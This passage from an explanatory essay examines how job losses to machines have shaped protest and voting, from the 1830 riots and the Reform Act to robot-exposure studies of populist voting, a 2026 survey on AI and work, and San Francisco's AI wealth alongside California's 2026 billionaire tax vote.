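The Luddites, who broke textile machinery mainly in 1811 and 1812, with scattered attacks until 1816, raise the same problem. The stocking frames they first attacked in Nottinghamshire had been in use for two centuries, though "Luddite" has come to mean someone who hates technology. The knitters complained about low piece rates, untrained workers, and wide frames that produced cheap, inferior goods. In early 1811, knitters at Arnold removed essential wires from the frames and left the wires in churches, to be returned when employers paid fair prices. When that failed,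 they smashed about 60 frames in one night. That November a crowd broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell and destroyed his wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

The Luddites in Yorkshire were in a position more like that of the threshers, because the shearing frames they attacked did work that skilled men had done by hand. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and repression largely ended the organized attacks in the cloth trades.

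### Local targets and lost work

Material grievance explains most of what the rioters of 1830 did. Their winter work was disappearing, the link between machines and riots was weaker where they could find other jobs, and the gang at Wingmore was willing to spare a farmer who gave up his machine. He would still have been far richer than they were, so envy of his wealth would have given them no reason to spare him.

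The rioters attacked people they knew, as we would expect from Cowen's version of local envy. But Hume thought that envy requires near-equality, and farmers stood well above their laborers. If envy had driven the riots, the rioters should have first attacked other laborers who still had work, or the women and boys who tended the machines. Instead they attacked employers and officials. The targets may have been local only because those were within reach. Aidt and colleagues note that most laborers would not travel more than about 10 kilometers, and the machine that had replaced a man was in a barn he could walk to, whereas few workers who lose their jobs to AI could find the machine responsible.

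A sense of unfairness may still have made laborers angrier about the loss. Threshing machines took away their winter wages and raised farmers' profits, so counts of riots cannot separate anger over the lost wages from anger over the farmers' gains. The demands for money and the protests over tithes suggest that some rioters thought better-off people owed them something, whether or not those people owned a machine.

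There are only a few signs of aggregate comparison. In Maidstone, radicals displayed the French revolutionary tricolor. One of the Elham men, from the same part of Kent as the first attack, reportedly said that the parsons would be next, and that the year after "we will make war upon the Statesmen." Anger at local machines could evidently extend to the national government, but there is little sign that it did for most rioters.

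### Repression and the Reform Act

Local magistrates responded slowly, partly because they relied on volunteers who often sympathized with the rioters. The Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parties, took office in November 1830 and within a month had arrested 2,000 people. Troops put down the riots, and the approach of spring brought back other farm work. Judges passed 252 death sentences, though Markwrite's *The Rural War* lists nineteen executions, with hundreds more rioters transported.

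The riots may have delayed mechanization. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The article published in 2020 doesn't repeat this finding, so the finding calls for some caution. Griffin describes a similar delay in Somerset, where riots in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun many threads at once, out of general use until the late 1780s. But in Lancashire, workers soon accepted the first jennies because the growing cotton industry gave them other jobs.

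The larger claim is that the riots helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats in Parliament to the new industrial cities and extended the vote to more property owners. In March 1831 the bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Controlling for earlier voting and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies.

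The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. The reformers' share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would explain about a third of the increase, less than the half that Aidt and Franck claim. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect. Nearby riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place. This makes it less likely that the rioters simply lived in areas that already favored reform.

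A second method, based on how far each constituency lay by road from the village where the riots began, gives a gain of about 2.5 points per riot. At 9.5 riots that would be 24 points, well above the whole increase. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, blames the inflated figure on ignoring how the effect of riots varied. He concludes that the historical evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution moved voters. His criticism of the larger estimate is persuasive. The smaller estimate is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that reformers gained more near the riots, and voters could have had motives other than fear.

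Members of Parliament seem to have paid less attention to the countryside. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that violence in towns had some influence on how members voted in March 1831, but rural violence had none. Petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more, as did members' own political interests. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue that the Whigs' main aim was to give Parliament more control over the government and its spending.

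The laborers themselves gained little. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm laborers still could not vote. In 1834 the new Parliament rewrote the poor laws, a change Aidt and Franck list among the measures that favored the old elite. Because the men who had lost their winter work had no vote, any political effect of the riots came through how property owners reacted. Workers who later lost jobs to industrial robots could take a similar complaint to the polls.

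## Industrial robots, AI and the vote for populist parties

Workers who lost out to industrial robots from the 1990s onward could vote, unlike the farm laborers of 1830, and researchers in the United States and Europe have studied how they voted. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, such as a welding arm in a car plant, that can do various tasks without an operator. Most of the research concerns populists, who claim to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and especially the radical right, which combines populism with nationalism and opposition to immigration.

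### How researchers measure exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry but not by town. To estimate how strongly robots affected a region, researchers look at which industries its people worked in beforehand and how many robots those industries went on to install nationwide:

Exposure = Σ sᵢ × (new robots in industry i ÷ workers in industry i).

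Here sᵢ is the share of the region's workers in industry i at the start, the figures in brackets are national, and Σ is the sum over all industries.

Suppose that carmakers across the country install 20 robots per thousand workers, food processors install 2, and other industries install none. In region A, 10% of workers make cars and 5% process food, so its exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 robots per thousand workers. In region B, 1% make cars and 10% process food, so its exposure is 0.01 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.4. Region A is about five times as exposed, even if its own factories bought none of the robots.

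Researchers leave out local robot purchases because factories buy more robots in good times, which also affect how people vote, so a local count would mix the two effects. They use the old job mix because a town that had lost its car workers to robots would look unexposed if measured by its current jobs. The weakness is that a high score mostly identifies places that used to make cars and similar goods, and many other changes in those places could also have affected votes.

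### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied this measure to 3,108 American counties. They compared the spread of robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. The share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county. Without controls, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with an increase 2.0 points larger.

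That figure fell to about 1.0 after controlling for unemployment, age, race, education and similar local differences. Controls for manufacturing, Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs raised it slightly, to 1.2, and comparing only counties within the same state lowered it to 0.5. The preferred estimate, 1.3, keeps all these controls but uses each area's job mix from 1980, which is less likely to reflect recent local troubles. On that estimate, region A would have swung toward Trump by 2.2 points more than region B. On the within-state estimate of 0.5, the difference would be 0.9 points.

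A second method used robot purchases in ten European countries in place of American ones. If European carmakers were buying robots at the same pace as American carmakers, the cause was probably the technology and not something specific to America. But European purchases predicted American exposure too weakly to be useful once all the controls were included.

Frey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if robots had spread more slowly. If exposure had risen 10% less, Trump would have lost Michigan. If it had risen 95% less, he would also have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260.

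The result depends on Pennsylvania, which Trump loses in this calculation by 0.01% of the vote, or about 600 of six million ballots. If the estimate were a few percent smaller, he would have kept the state and the presidency. The last column below repeats the calculation with the simpler estimate.

| Trump's margin | Actual | 95% less robot growth, preferred estimate | 95% less robot growth, plainer estimate |
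|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.72% | −0.01% | 0.42% |
| Wisconsin | 0.76% | −0.26% | 0.34% |
| Michigan | 0.22% | −3.75% | −1.43% |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 260–278 | 290–248 |

The method also compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it can't measure robots' effects on the whole country, such as making cars cheaper for everybody. It is fair to conclude that robots helped Trump in places like Michigan, but the claim that they decided the election has much weaker support.

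Trump hardly mentioned technology in his campaign. He promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which machines had taken. Some workers were aware of this. In a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they were out of work, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines. But no candidate in 2016 campaigned against automation, so voters could only choose the candidate who promised change.

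### A worker's own loss or the region's

County-level results don't show whether the people who changed their vote were workers replaced by robots or neighbors who watched the town decline. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examines both possibilities in 14 Western European countries.

The first analysis covered regions in 83 national elections between the early 1990s and 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's robot exposure raised the radical right's share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7%. To avoid picking up the effects of domestic politics, the analysis used the spread of robots in other countries to predict their spread in each country.

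They then built a measure for individuals. A person's current job is a poor guide, because someone whom a robot pushed out of a car plant may now be cleaning a restaurant, a job that robots don't threaten. So they used labor surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of that age, sex, education and region would probably have had before the robots came. They scored each occupation by how easily machines could do it, and multiplied the person's average score by the growth in the country's robots:

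Individual exposure = growth in robots × Σ (probability of having had job j × how easily machines can do job j).

Suppose a country's stock of robots grows by 20% in the two years before an election. A man with little schooling has an average score of 0.7, and a woman with a degree in the same region has 0.3. Multiplying these scores by the robot growth gives exposures of 0.14 and 0.06. The estimated effect is about 0.55 per unit of exposure, so he is about 4.4 percentage points more likely than she is to vote for the radical right.

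Among roughly 98,000 voters, a one-standard-deviation rise in individual exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. When occupations were scored by how much their workers feared new technology, the figure was 1.3 points. Controlling for lasting differences between regions and for each region's trend over time hardly changed the estimate. Voters therefore seem to respond to their own prospects, not just those of their area.

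The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers elections in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. It reports that exposed individuals showed clear signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction, but that these signs disappeared in regional averages because automation creates winners and losers in the same place. According to Bocconi University, support for the radical right was 3.5 points higher among voters at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, when its average support was about 5%.

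The individual measure has a serious weakness. In any one election, everyone in a country faces the same growth in robots, so voters' exposure differs only because of their age, sex, education and region. Men with little education may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The 2019 paper could not simply control for age, sex and education, since the measure is built from them. Controlling for social class, general values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the estimate by about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.42. It would be more convincing to show that the gap between vulnerable and other voters widened fastest where robots spread fastest, but the measure combines that widening with any gap that was always there.

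Exposed people's accounts of their own lives mostly fit material grievance. They were less likely to have permanent contracts, more worried about losing their jobs and more likely to say that their household income was not enough. They were also more likely to consider their pay inappropriate, which sounds like relative deprivation.

The study doesn't show whether living near winners makes losers angrier. Bocconi University reports that the gap between the most and least exposed people in their probability of voting for the radical right was just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in northern France in 2002. The gap was larger in France only because exposure varied more there. A test of local comparison would need to compare equally vulnerable workers, some living among thriving engineers and others among people in the same position as themselves.

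Robots may also have damaged the legitimacy of political institutions more than the legitimacy of automation. Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked, and felt less able to influence politics. Frey and colleagues' account of the 2016 US election is similar, since 82% of voters in the exit polls thought Trump was the candidate who could bring change.

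### Trade, immigration and culture

Trade is the most obvious rival explanation, because imports from China also destroyed factory jobs and moved voters toward nationalists. Frey and colleagues found that their estimate barely changed when they controlled for Chinese imports, partly because the industries that bought robots were often not the ones facing Chinese competition. Anelli and colleagues found in 2021 that their result held after they controlled for globalization, nativism (hostility to foreigners), cultural traditionalism and feeling under threat in society.

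Controlling for attitudes can also hide part of the effect of robots on voting, if losing a good job makes people more hostile to immigrants and that hostility changes their vote. The 2019 paper cites experiments in which people asked to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. It also cites evidence that people want protection from imports even when technology caused the job losses. Cultural and economic causes are hard to separate if one works through the other. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said automation was one of several processes behind the political change.

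It is still odd that people who lost income turned to parties that offer little redistribution. In the 2019 paper, exposure moved voters toward protectionist right-wing parties and away from the mainstream left and right, with no clear effect on support for the protectionist left. The 2021 article found some movement to the radical left, but it was only a third as strong as the movement to the radical right, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution lost credibility after the financial crisis, and that the mainstream left had moved toward the center.

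Stanig suspects that the decline of unions also mattered, since unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, is about the link between robots and that decline. If he is right, the same job losses could have helped the left in a country with strong unions.

The European figures are averages, and the effect probably differs between countries because robots did not affect jobs the same way everywhere. The 2019 paper reports that each additional robot in an American labor market eliminated about six jobs. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory losses, and the harm fell largely on young people, who found fewer factory openings. Voters also had different options. Disappointed Americans had two major parties to choose from, while many Europeans could vote for a radical-right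 party without handing power to a single opposing party.

### Status and the limits of welfare

Many of the people whom Anelli and colleagues count as exposed never lost a job. The political scientist Thomas Kurer argues in *The Declining Middle* (2020) that the populist right appeals to workers who still have routine jobs but feel that their place in society is slipping. According to the 2019 paper, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found in 2017 that men with less education saw their standing in society fall between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who felt they had low status were more likely to support the radical right.

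Status is always relative, so this explanation involves social comparison, but it doesn't identify which comparison matters. Someone who says that people like him count for less than they used to may be thinking of the whole country, or of an old classmate who went to college and now earns twice as much.

If hardship alone drove the populist vote, generous benefits should have reduced it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites Jane Gingrich's 2019 work as evidence that welfare spending did little to moderate the backlash. This supports the status explanation less than it may appear to, because governments often spend most where job losses are worst, which can make spending look ineffective, and because benefits seldom replace a whole wage.

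Julian Jacobs, who works at Oxford University and the AI company Google DeepMind, offers a more direct test. He writes the guaranteed income T that would persuade a person to give up work as

T = M + (N_work − N_home) / α,

where M is their pay, N_work is what they get from work besides money, N_home is what they would get from life without the job, and α is how much they value an extra dollar. Suppose someone earns $60,000 and would need another $6,000 to make up for the lost company and sense of purpose. A benefit equal to their full salary would leave them feeling $6,000 worse off.

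Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian sample came from an online panel and consisted mostly of educated office workers. He asked respondents with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%. About 75% said they would quit for their full salary or less, and 20% would not quit even for 120%.

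Among people who accepted some offer to quit, those who valued their job chiefly for its status accepted the least, a median of 60% of salary, compared with 70% for those who valued it for pay and 80% for those who valued it for purpose. More than half of the status group said they would look for other paid work or start a business. These findings fit badly with the theory that money can't compensate for lost status. However, quitting with a guaranteed income is very different from losing a job to a machine, because a person who quits can present it to the neighbors as a choice.

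The survey also suggests that welfare may affect how people feel about AI, whether or not it affects their votes. Danes, who get generous support when they lose a job, were the least worried that AI would replace them. Only 14% of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. But Denmark and Britain differ in many other ways, including how pessimistic people are about the economy.

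### Whether AI repeats the pattern

*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?*, a preprint on 26 European countries, starts by contrasting robots, which mainly affected the middle-skilled working class, with AI, which may take over cognitive tasks. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of industrial robots, suggests that educated workers might worry more than others partly because they read more about automation. Their worry about AI may also be justified, since Jacobs notes that workers worry most in the occupations where AI could do more of the tasks.

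So far, people with this worry don't seem more likely to vote for populist parties. Jacobs found no significant link between expecting AI to replace one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, among either office or manual workers. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were, if anything, less likely to support such parties. Among people who valued their work for its purpose, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of support.

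These results are a poor test of whether AI will affect voting as robots did. The survey question combined mainstream right-wing parties with populist ones, and in the United States and India that category presumably included the party in power. Workers who blamed the government for not protecting them from AI would have turned away from that party. The robot studies also measured exposure from job records, while Jacobs measured people's expectations, and most of those who expected to lose their jobs still had them.

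Agreeing that "AI will replace my job" also turned out to be a bad measure of fear. Among people who expected to be replaced, roughly half of those who valued work for its purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the pay. People who expected to be replaced also tended to take a more favorable view of AI's effect on politics. But expecting replacement made little difference to the view of clerical staff, the office workers whose jobs most resemble the routine work that earlier machines took over.

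Discontent was more closely linked to expected harm to the whole industry than to the expected loss of one's own job. Jacobs surveyed about 1,500 British workers on whether the economic and political system was "rigged to serve the rich and powerful." Each standard deviation of expected harm to jobs in their industry was associated with 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations more agreement, depending on what people valued in their work. That is about as large as the difference between people with and without a degree. Expecting to lose one's own job was not associated with more agreement. Among manual and service workers, those who expected to be replaced were slightly less likely to call the system rigged.

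This looks more like the group deprivation that Runciman described than like envy of a colleague. People seem to have judged the system by what they expected to happen to others in their line of work, and blamed the rich and powerful in general. But Jacobs makes no causal claim. The survey covers a single point in time, and people who already distrust the system may expect AI to harm their industry for that reason.

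British office workers who expected AI to replace them also favored redistribution more, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected replacement. Manual workers showed no such pattern. If this holds up, AI could push the workers it hurts in a different political direction from those hurt by robots. Workers hurt by AI are more likely to have degrees, and in the four countries graduates had about 39% lower odds than others of supporting a right-wing or populist party, with income and age held fixed. An out-of-work paralegal may be as angry as an out-of-work welder but vote for a left-wing party that promises to tax AI companies.

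Younger workers may react differently. Workers aged 41 or under were more likely than older ones to expect AI to replace them, and Jacobs cites research suggesting that entry-level jobs are the most exposed. In Hirschman's tunnel analogy, these workers are the drivers who still expected their lane to move. A 25-year-old who can't find a first job as an analyst has little pay to lose, but she misses out on the career she saw older analysts have. The robot studies partly capture such people because they take into account the jobs a person would once have got, but Jacobs's question about replacement does not cover people without a job.

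The usual regional measure will also work less well for AI. If the formula used AI use by industry instead of robots, the most exposed places would be well-paid cities with many programmers, analysts and lawyers. Robots usually meant fewer jobs for production workers, whereas AI can make one programmer more productive and another redundant. The 2019 paper describes a British study of computerization, which found that educated workers in computer-heavy industries became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour, while those who lost out leaned toward the anti-EU party UKIP. If AI divides a city in the same way, its total vote could stay the same while its residents moved in opposite directions.

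Local comparison should be strongest in those cities, because the winners and losers there often have the same education and the same kind of job, and Danes considered income gaps between such people the least fair. With industrial robots, the engineers who gained and the assembly workers who lost had rarely been so similar.

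## San Francisco's AI wealth and California's billionaire tax vote

San Francisco is the most extreme of those cities. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there, and in 2026 both were preparing to go public, which would let employees sell their shares on a stock exchange. If local comparison produces political anger anywhere, it should do so in San Francisco. On November 3, 2026, residents could vote on California's proposed billionaire tax.

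### Rents, home prices and shares

The median San Francisco home sold for $1.7 million in May 2026, almost four times the national median and 16% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. The average apartment rented for $3,827 a month, more than in New York and more than double the national average of $1,742. Maxwell (2026), in *The ‘AI Elite’ Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers Feel Priced...*, dates the surge in rents to November 2025 and cites a survey that put the typical rent at $4,000 by April.

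In neighborhoods such as the Marina, Pacific Heights and South of Market, about 3% of apartments were vacant, down from roughly 13% in 2020. This drop exaggerates the effect of AI because the pandemic had emptied much of the city in 2020. Still, *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (Ludden, 2026) describes bidding wars for rentals and a fear that more residents will have to leave, as many did in earlier tech booms.

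When Californians voted, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had gone public, so their employees' fortunes were still partly on paper. OpenAI paid its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, Tech Brew reports. The New York Times expected the two companies' listings and SpaceX's to create about 20 billionaires, while Maxwell reports a higher estimate of dozens among current and former employees. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, compared the listings with Uber's in 2019, which valued the company at about $82 billion. He said that estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were more than ten times that.

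### "Not good enough to live here"

Maxwell recounts that Adam Woodbury and Katrine Razniak, who together earned well into the middle six figures, spent three months in the spring of 2026 looking for a one-bedroom apartment for less than $5,000 a month. They saw about 30 and gave up after others kept outbidding them. Razniak stayed in a shared apartment in Haight-Ashbury, where she pays $1,650 a month, and Woodbury moved to Carnelian Bay, near Lake Tahoe. Woodbury told the Times that he felt "not good enough to live here anymore," which he attributed to not working at an AI company.

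This doesn't seem like hardship. A rent of $5,000 a month is 15% of the couple's joint pre-tax income of $400,000, so they could have bid more. Woodbury was complaining about his standing relative to people in his own trade, as Hume would have expected. But the Times was looking for well-paid people who felt outranked, and a few interviews don't show how many others feel the same.

The formula from the start of this reference gives some idea of how much comparison could hurt relative to rent. Suppose an engineer earns $180,000, the salary Tech Brew uses as its example, and rents an apartment for $4,000 a month. If his rent had risen by 16%, as home prices did, he would be paying $6,600 more a year, or 3.7% of his salary. Now suppose he compares himself with the mean of ten people in his trade, who all earned $180,000 until one joined OpenAI and received another $1.5 million in stock, raising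 the mean to $330,000. With γ at 0.5, he feels as if he had lost 1 − (180/330)^0.5, or 26%, of his pay, which is about $47,000. If he compares himself with the median instead, he loses nothing. Comparison could therefore hurt him seven times as much as the rent increase or not at all, and nobody has measured whether San Franciscans compare themselves with the mean or the median.

The two are also hard to separate in a city that builds few homes. Suppose 120 households want the 100 apartments in a neighborhood, and landlords choose the highest bidders. A household with the 95th-highest income gets one. If ten AI employees with higher incomes then arrive, that household drops to 105th and gets nothing, although its own pay hasn't changed and it may envy nobody. Whether it can live there depends on its relative income. Woodbury's remark may accurately describe being outbid for housing as well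 as express hurt pride.

Hirschman's tunnel effect should soften resentment among people who can still join an AI company, because they can hope for similar gains. Tech Brew mentions several leading researchers who had recently left Google for rivals that were not yet public. Engineers who can't make that move have less reason for hope.

### The tech buses of 2013 and 2014

Maxwell notes that well-paid tech workers like these probably helped push up rents themselves when they arrived. Protesters targeted such workers during the previous boom. In December 2013, they surrounded a shuttle bus in the Mission District that was taking Google employees to work in Silicon Valley. The private buses used city bus stops without paying, while ordinary drivers who stopped there risked a fine. Protesters linked the buses to evictions, which were rising as landlords emptied buildings to sell them.

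The dispute was mostly material. Tenants were losing their homes, and the city responded by charging the companies $1 each time a bus used a stop. The protesters and the engineers weren't near-equals in Hume's sense. The buses played a role similar to that of the threshing machines in 1830, as the visible part of a distant company that people could reach on foot. Some of the anger became personal, and in January 2014 protesters went to the Berkeley home of a Google engineer. But the best-known display of contempt for the protesters was staged. At the first protest, a man shouted that people who couldn't afford the city should leave. News outlets took him for a Google employee, but he turned out to be a union organizer.

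Despite that anger, San Francisco voters rejected a tax on investors who bought apartment buildings and quickly resold them, by about 54% to 46%, in November 2014. The measure addressed the protesters' complaint much more directly than a statewide tax on billionaires would have. The contrast with Woodbury suggests that people who lose their homes organize, whereas people who envy their peers move away or look for a better job, as the low-paid university employees in California did. But two episodes are slim evidence, and well-paid people can afford to move.

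### What Proposition 40 proposed

In California, citizens can put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. A health care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, used this process to propose a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. The tax would have been due in 2027. According to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026), health care would have received nine-tenths of the revenue. Education, food aid and the cost of administering the tax would have shared the remaining tenth. The union wanted to replace federal health funding that President Trump's 2025 budget law had cut.

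The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to raise tens of billions, and possibly to cause a lasting loss of up to $1 billion a year in income tax. Researchers at Stanford's conservative-leaning Hoover Institution estimated that it would raise about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30% of the wealth it targeted had already left the state. They thought California would end up $38.9 billion worse off after counting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay.

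That last figure implies about $69 billion in lost income tax. Another paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, estimated that billionaires pay California about $3.2 billion a year in income tax in total. At that rate, the state would lose $69 billion only if every billionaire stayed away for more than 21 years. The Hoover estimate must assume much larger yearly payments or losses that last for decades. Voters were unlikely to work this out, but credible people had told them the tax could cost them money, which is a reason to vote no that has nothing to do with envy or admiration.

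Prominent Democrats disagreed about the tax too. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna, who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, campaigned for it. In June, the union offered to cut the rate to 2% but couldn't reach a deal with Newsom.

### What Californians voted for

Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count when the Associated Press called the result on November 9, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Later ballots narrowed the gap, and by November 20 the no vote was 52%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The state will publish certified results by December 11, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026).

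Billionaires had also paid for a rival measure, Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and most retroactive taxes. It passed narrowly, leading by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). Because it amends the state constitution, only another statewide vote can undo it.

On the same ballot, Californians voted to keep a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000 indefinitely, with the money going to education. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) call these results mixed signals in *Tax the rich*.

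Cowen's theory could explain them. If people resent the rich people they know, they should be more willing to tax someone earning $400,000, who may be a colleague or a cousin, than a billionaire they have never met. The income tax also falls on ordinary AI company employees, whose average stock pay alone is four times the threshold. Proposition 40 would have fallen only on founders, investors and the richest early employees.

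The other differences between the two taxes explain the results at least as well. Voters were keeping an existing income tax, which can be collected without valuing private companies. A billionaire can avoid a one-time wealth tax by leaving before the cutoff date, and Newsweek reports that the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page had begun to move out of the state by then. ABC News reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million and that Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners, including 8.4% above $1 million. Few voters have neighbors who earn that much. Voters in three states were willing to tax very high incomes, which suggests that Californians objected to the kind of tax and not to taxing distant people.

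### How San Francisco and other places voted

La Vie Zine's *SF Has More Billionaires Than Any City in California* (2026), a reprint of a story by the public broadcaster KQED, reports that 33 of the 166 billionaires registered to vote in California live in San Francisco, more than twice as many as in any other city in the state. It also reports that 52.83% of the 198,536 votes counted in San Francisco by November 4 were in favor of the billionaire tax. By November 6, the city's yes vote had reached 55%, according to Ma (2026), in *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax*. It probably rose a little more after that, since the statewide yes vote rose from 45% that day to about 48% two weeks later.

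The count moved toward yes everywhere, so a fair comparison between places uses results from the same stage. *California billionaire tax, Prop. 40, trailing in early results* (David, 2026) reports that on election night, with half the votes counted, the tax was nearly 15 points behind statewide and San Francisco was almost evenly split. *California's billionaire tax is failing* (Reese, 2026) gives election-night totals of 173,000 yes votes and 283,000 no votes in the four counties around Sacramento, where few tech billionaires live.

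| Place | Yes on Proposition 40 | State at about the same time | Most households |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (Ma) | 55% | 45% | Rent |
| Los Angeles County (Ma) | 53% | 45% | Rent |
| Santa Clara County (Ma) | 45% | 45% | Own |
| Sacramento region (Reese) | 38% | About 43% | Own |

Local comparison predicts more support for the tax where people live near those who have gained most from AI. San Francisco and Sacramento fit that prediction, but Santa Clara County, which contains much of Silicon Valley, voted exactly like the state as a whole. San Mateo County, also home to tech billionaires, opposed the tax. La Vie Zine reports that 12 of the Bay Area's 20 richest people live in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. The tax was ahead in Mendocino and Humboldt, rural counties on the northern coast with little or no AI industry.

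Ma suggests that Silicon Valley voted no because many founders and investors there hope to become billionaires. That would be an example of the tunnel effect, but aspiring billionaires can't account for 55% of the voters in a county of nearly two million people. More of those voters may have thought their own jobs depended on the founders staying.

Within San Francisco, the vote followed neighborhood wealth. Between 50% and 70% of voters said yes in the Mission, Bayview-Hunters Point, the Tenderloin, SoMa, Hayes Valley and Parkside. Most of the no votes came from the Marina, Cow Hollow, Pacific Heights, Seacliff and Twin Peaks, which include some of the city's richest areas. Billionaires' neighbors were therefore among the least willing to tax them, although many of those neighbors are very rich too. The support came from poorer residents who live a mile or two away and move in different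 social circles.

### Rival explanations for the vote

Party explains much of the difference between the coast and the interior. Placer and El Dorado, the two counties near Sacramento where the no side won most heavily, usually vote Republican. But party doesn't explain the pattern around San Francisco. Marin County, across the Golden Gate Bridge, votes about as heavily Democratic as the city but rejected the tax. Los Angeles County is less Democratic than Santa Clara or San Mateo, yet approved it. Newsom and Sanders took opposite sides, so Democrats had no single party line to follow.

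*A National Blue Wave, a Local Reckoning for Progressives* (Bultman, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an election that was much more complicated for San Francisco's progressives than for Democrats nationally, so the city was not simply moving left.

Income matches the vote well across San Francisco's neighborhoods but less well across counties, because Marin's typical household income is similar to San Francisco's. Renting could explain the split among these counties, since most households rent in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while most own their homes in Marin, San Mateo and Santa Clara. But it matches the city's neighborhoods less well. Most households in the Marina rent, yet the Marina voted no, and Parkside, a west-side neighborhood of mostly homeowners, voted yes. Most households in Mendocino and Humboldt counties also own their homes.

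A tighter rental market alone does not seem to explain the vote, though the vacancy figures allow only a rough test. Maxwell reports that vacancies fell to about 3% in the Marina, Pacific Heights and SoMa, but the Marina and Pacific Heights opposed the tax while SoMa supported it.

Housing measures on the same ballot don't show a surge of anger about rent either. Gilman (2026), in *One San Francisco affordable-housing measure set to pass, but other in doubt*, reported on election night that one of two measures was ahead. One of them, Proposition C, would have raised the city's yearly spending on affordable housing from about $50 million to as much as $125 million. Voters did approve a progressive parcel tax, a property tax designed to charge some owners more than others, to help close the transit system's budget gap (Hughes, 2026, *Proposition H*). San Franciscans may simply be more willing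 than other Californians to pay for public services, or to have others pay for them.

Health care might also have attracted voters who had no strong feelings about billionaires. The union chose a popular purpose for the tax, and many residents of the Tenderloin and Bayview depend on public health insurance. For them, a yes vote would be a response to the threatened loss of federal money. But the same union backed Proposition 44, which would have controlled how clinics spend their money, and voters rejected that too. When KQED asked Bay Area voters for their reasons, some said that billionaires should pay their fair share and others worried about a "brain drain," and neither reason involves someone the voter knows.

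### What $378 million bought

Hwang reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax, more than ten times what its supporters spent. That is about $65 for each of the 5.8 million no votes counted by November 9, compared with at most $7 for each yes vote. Brin alone gave over $100 million. Newsweek reports that the main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million.

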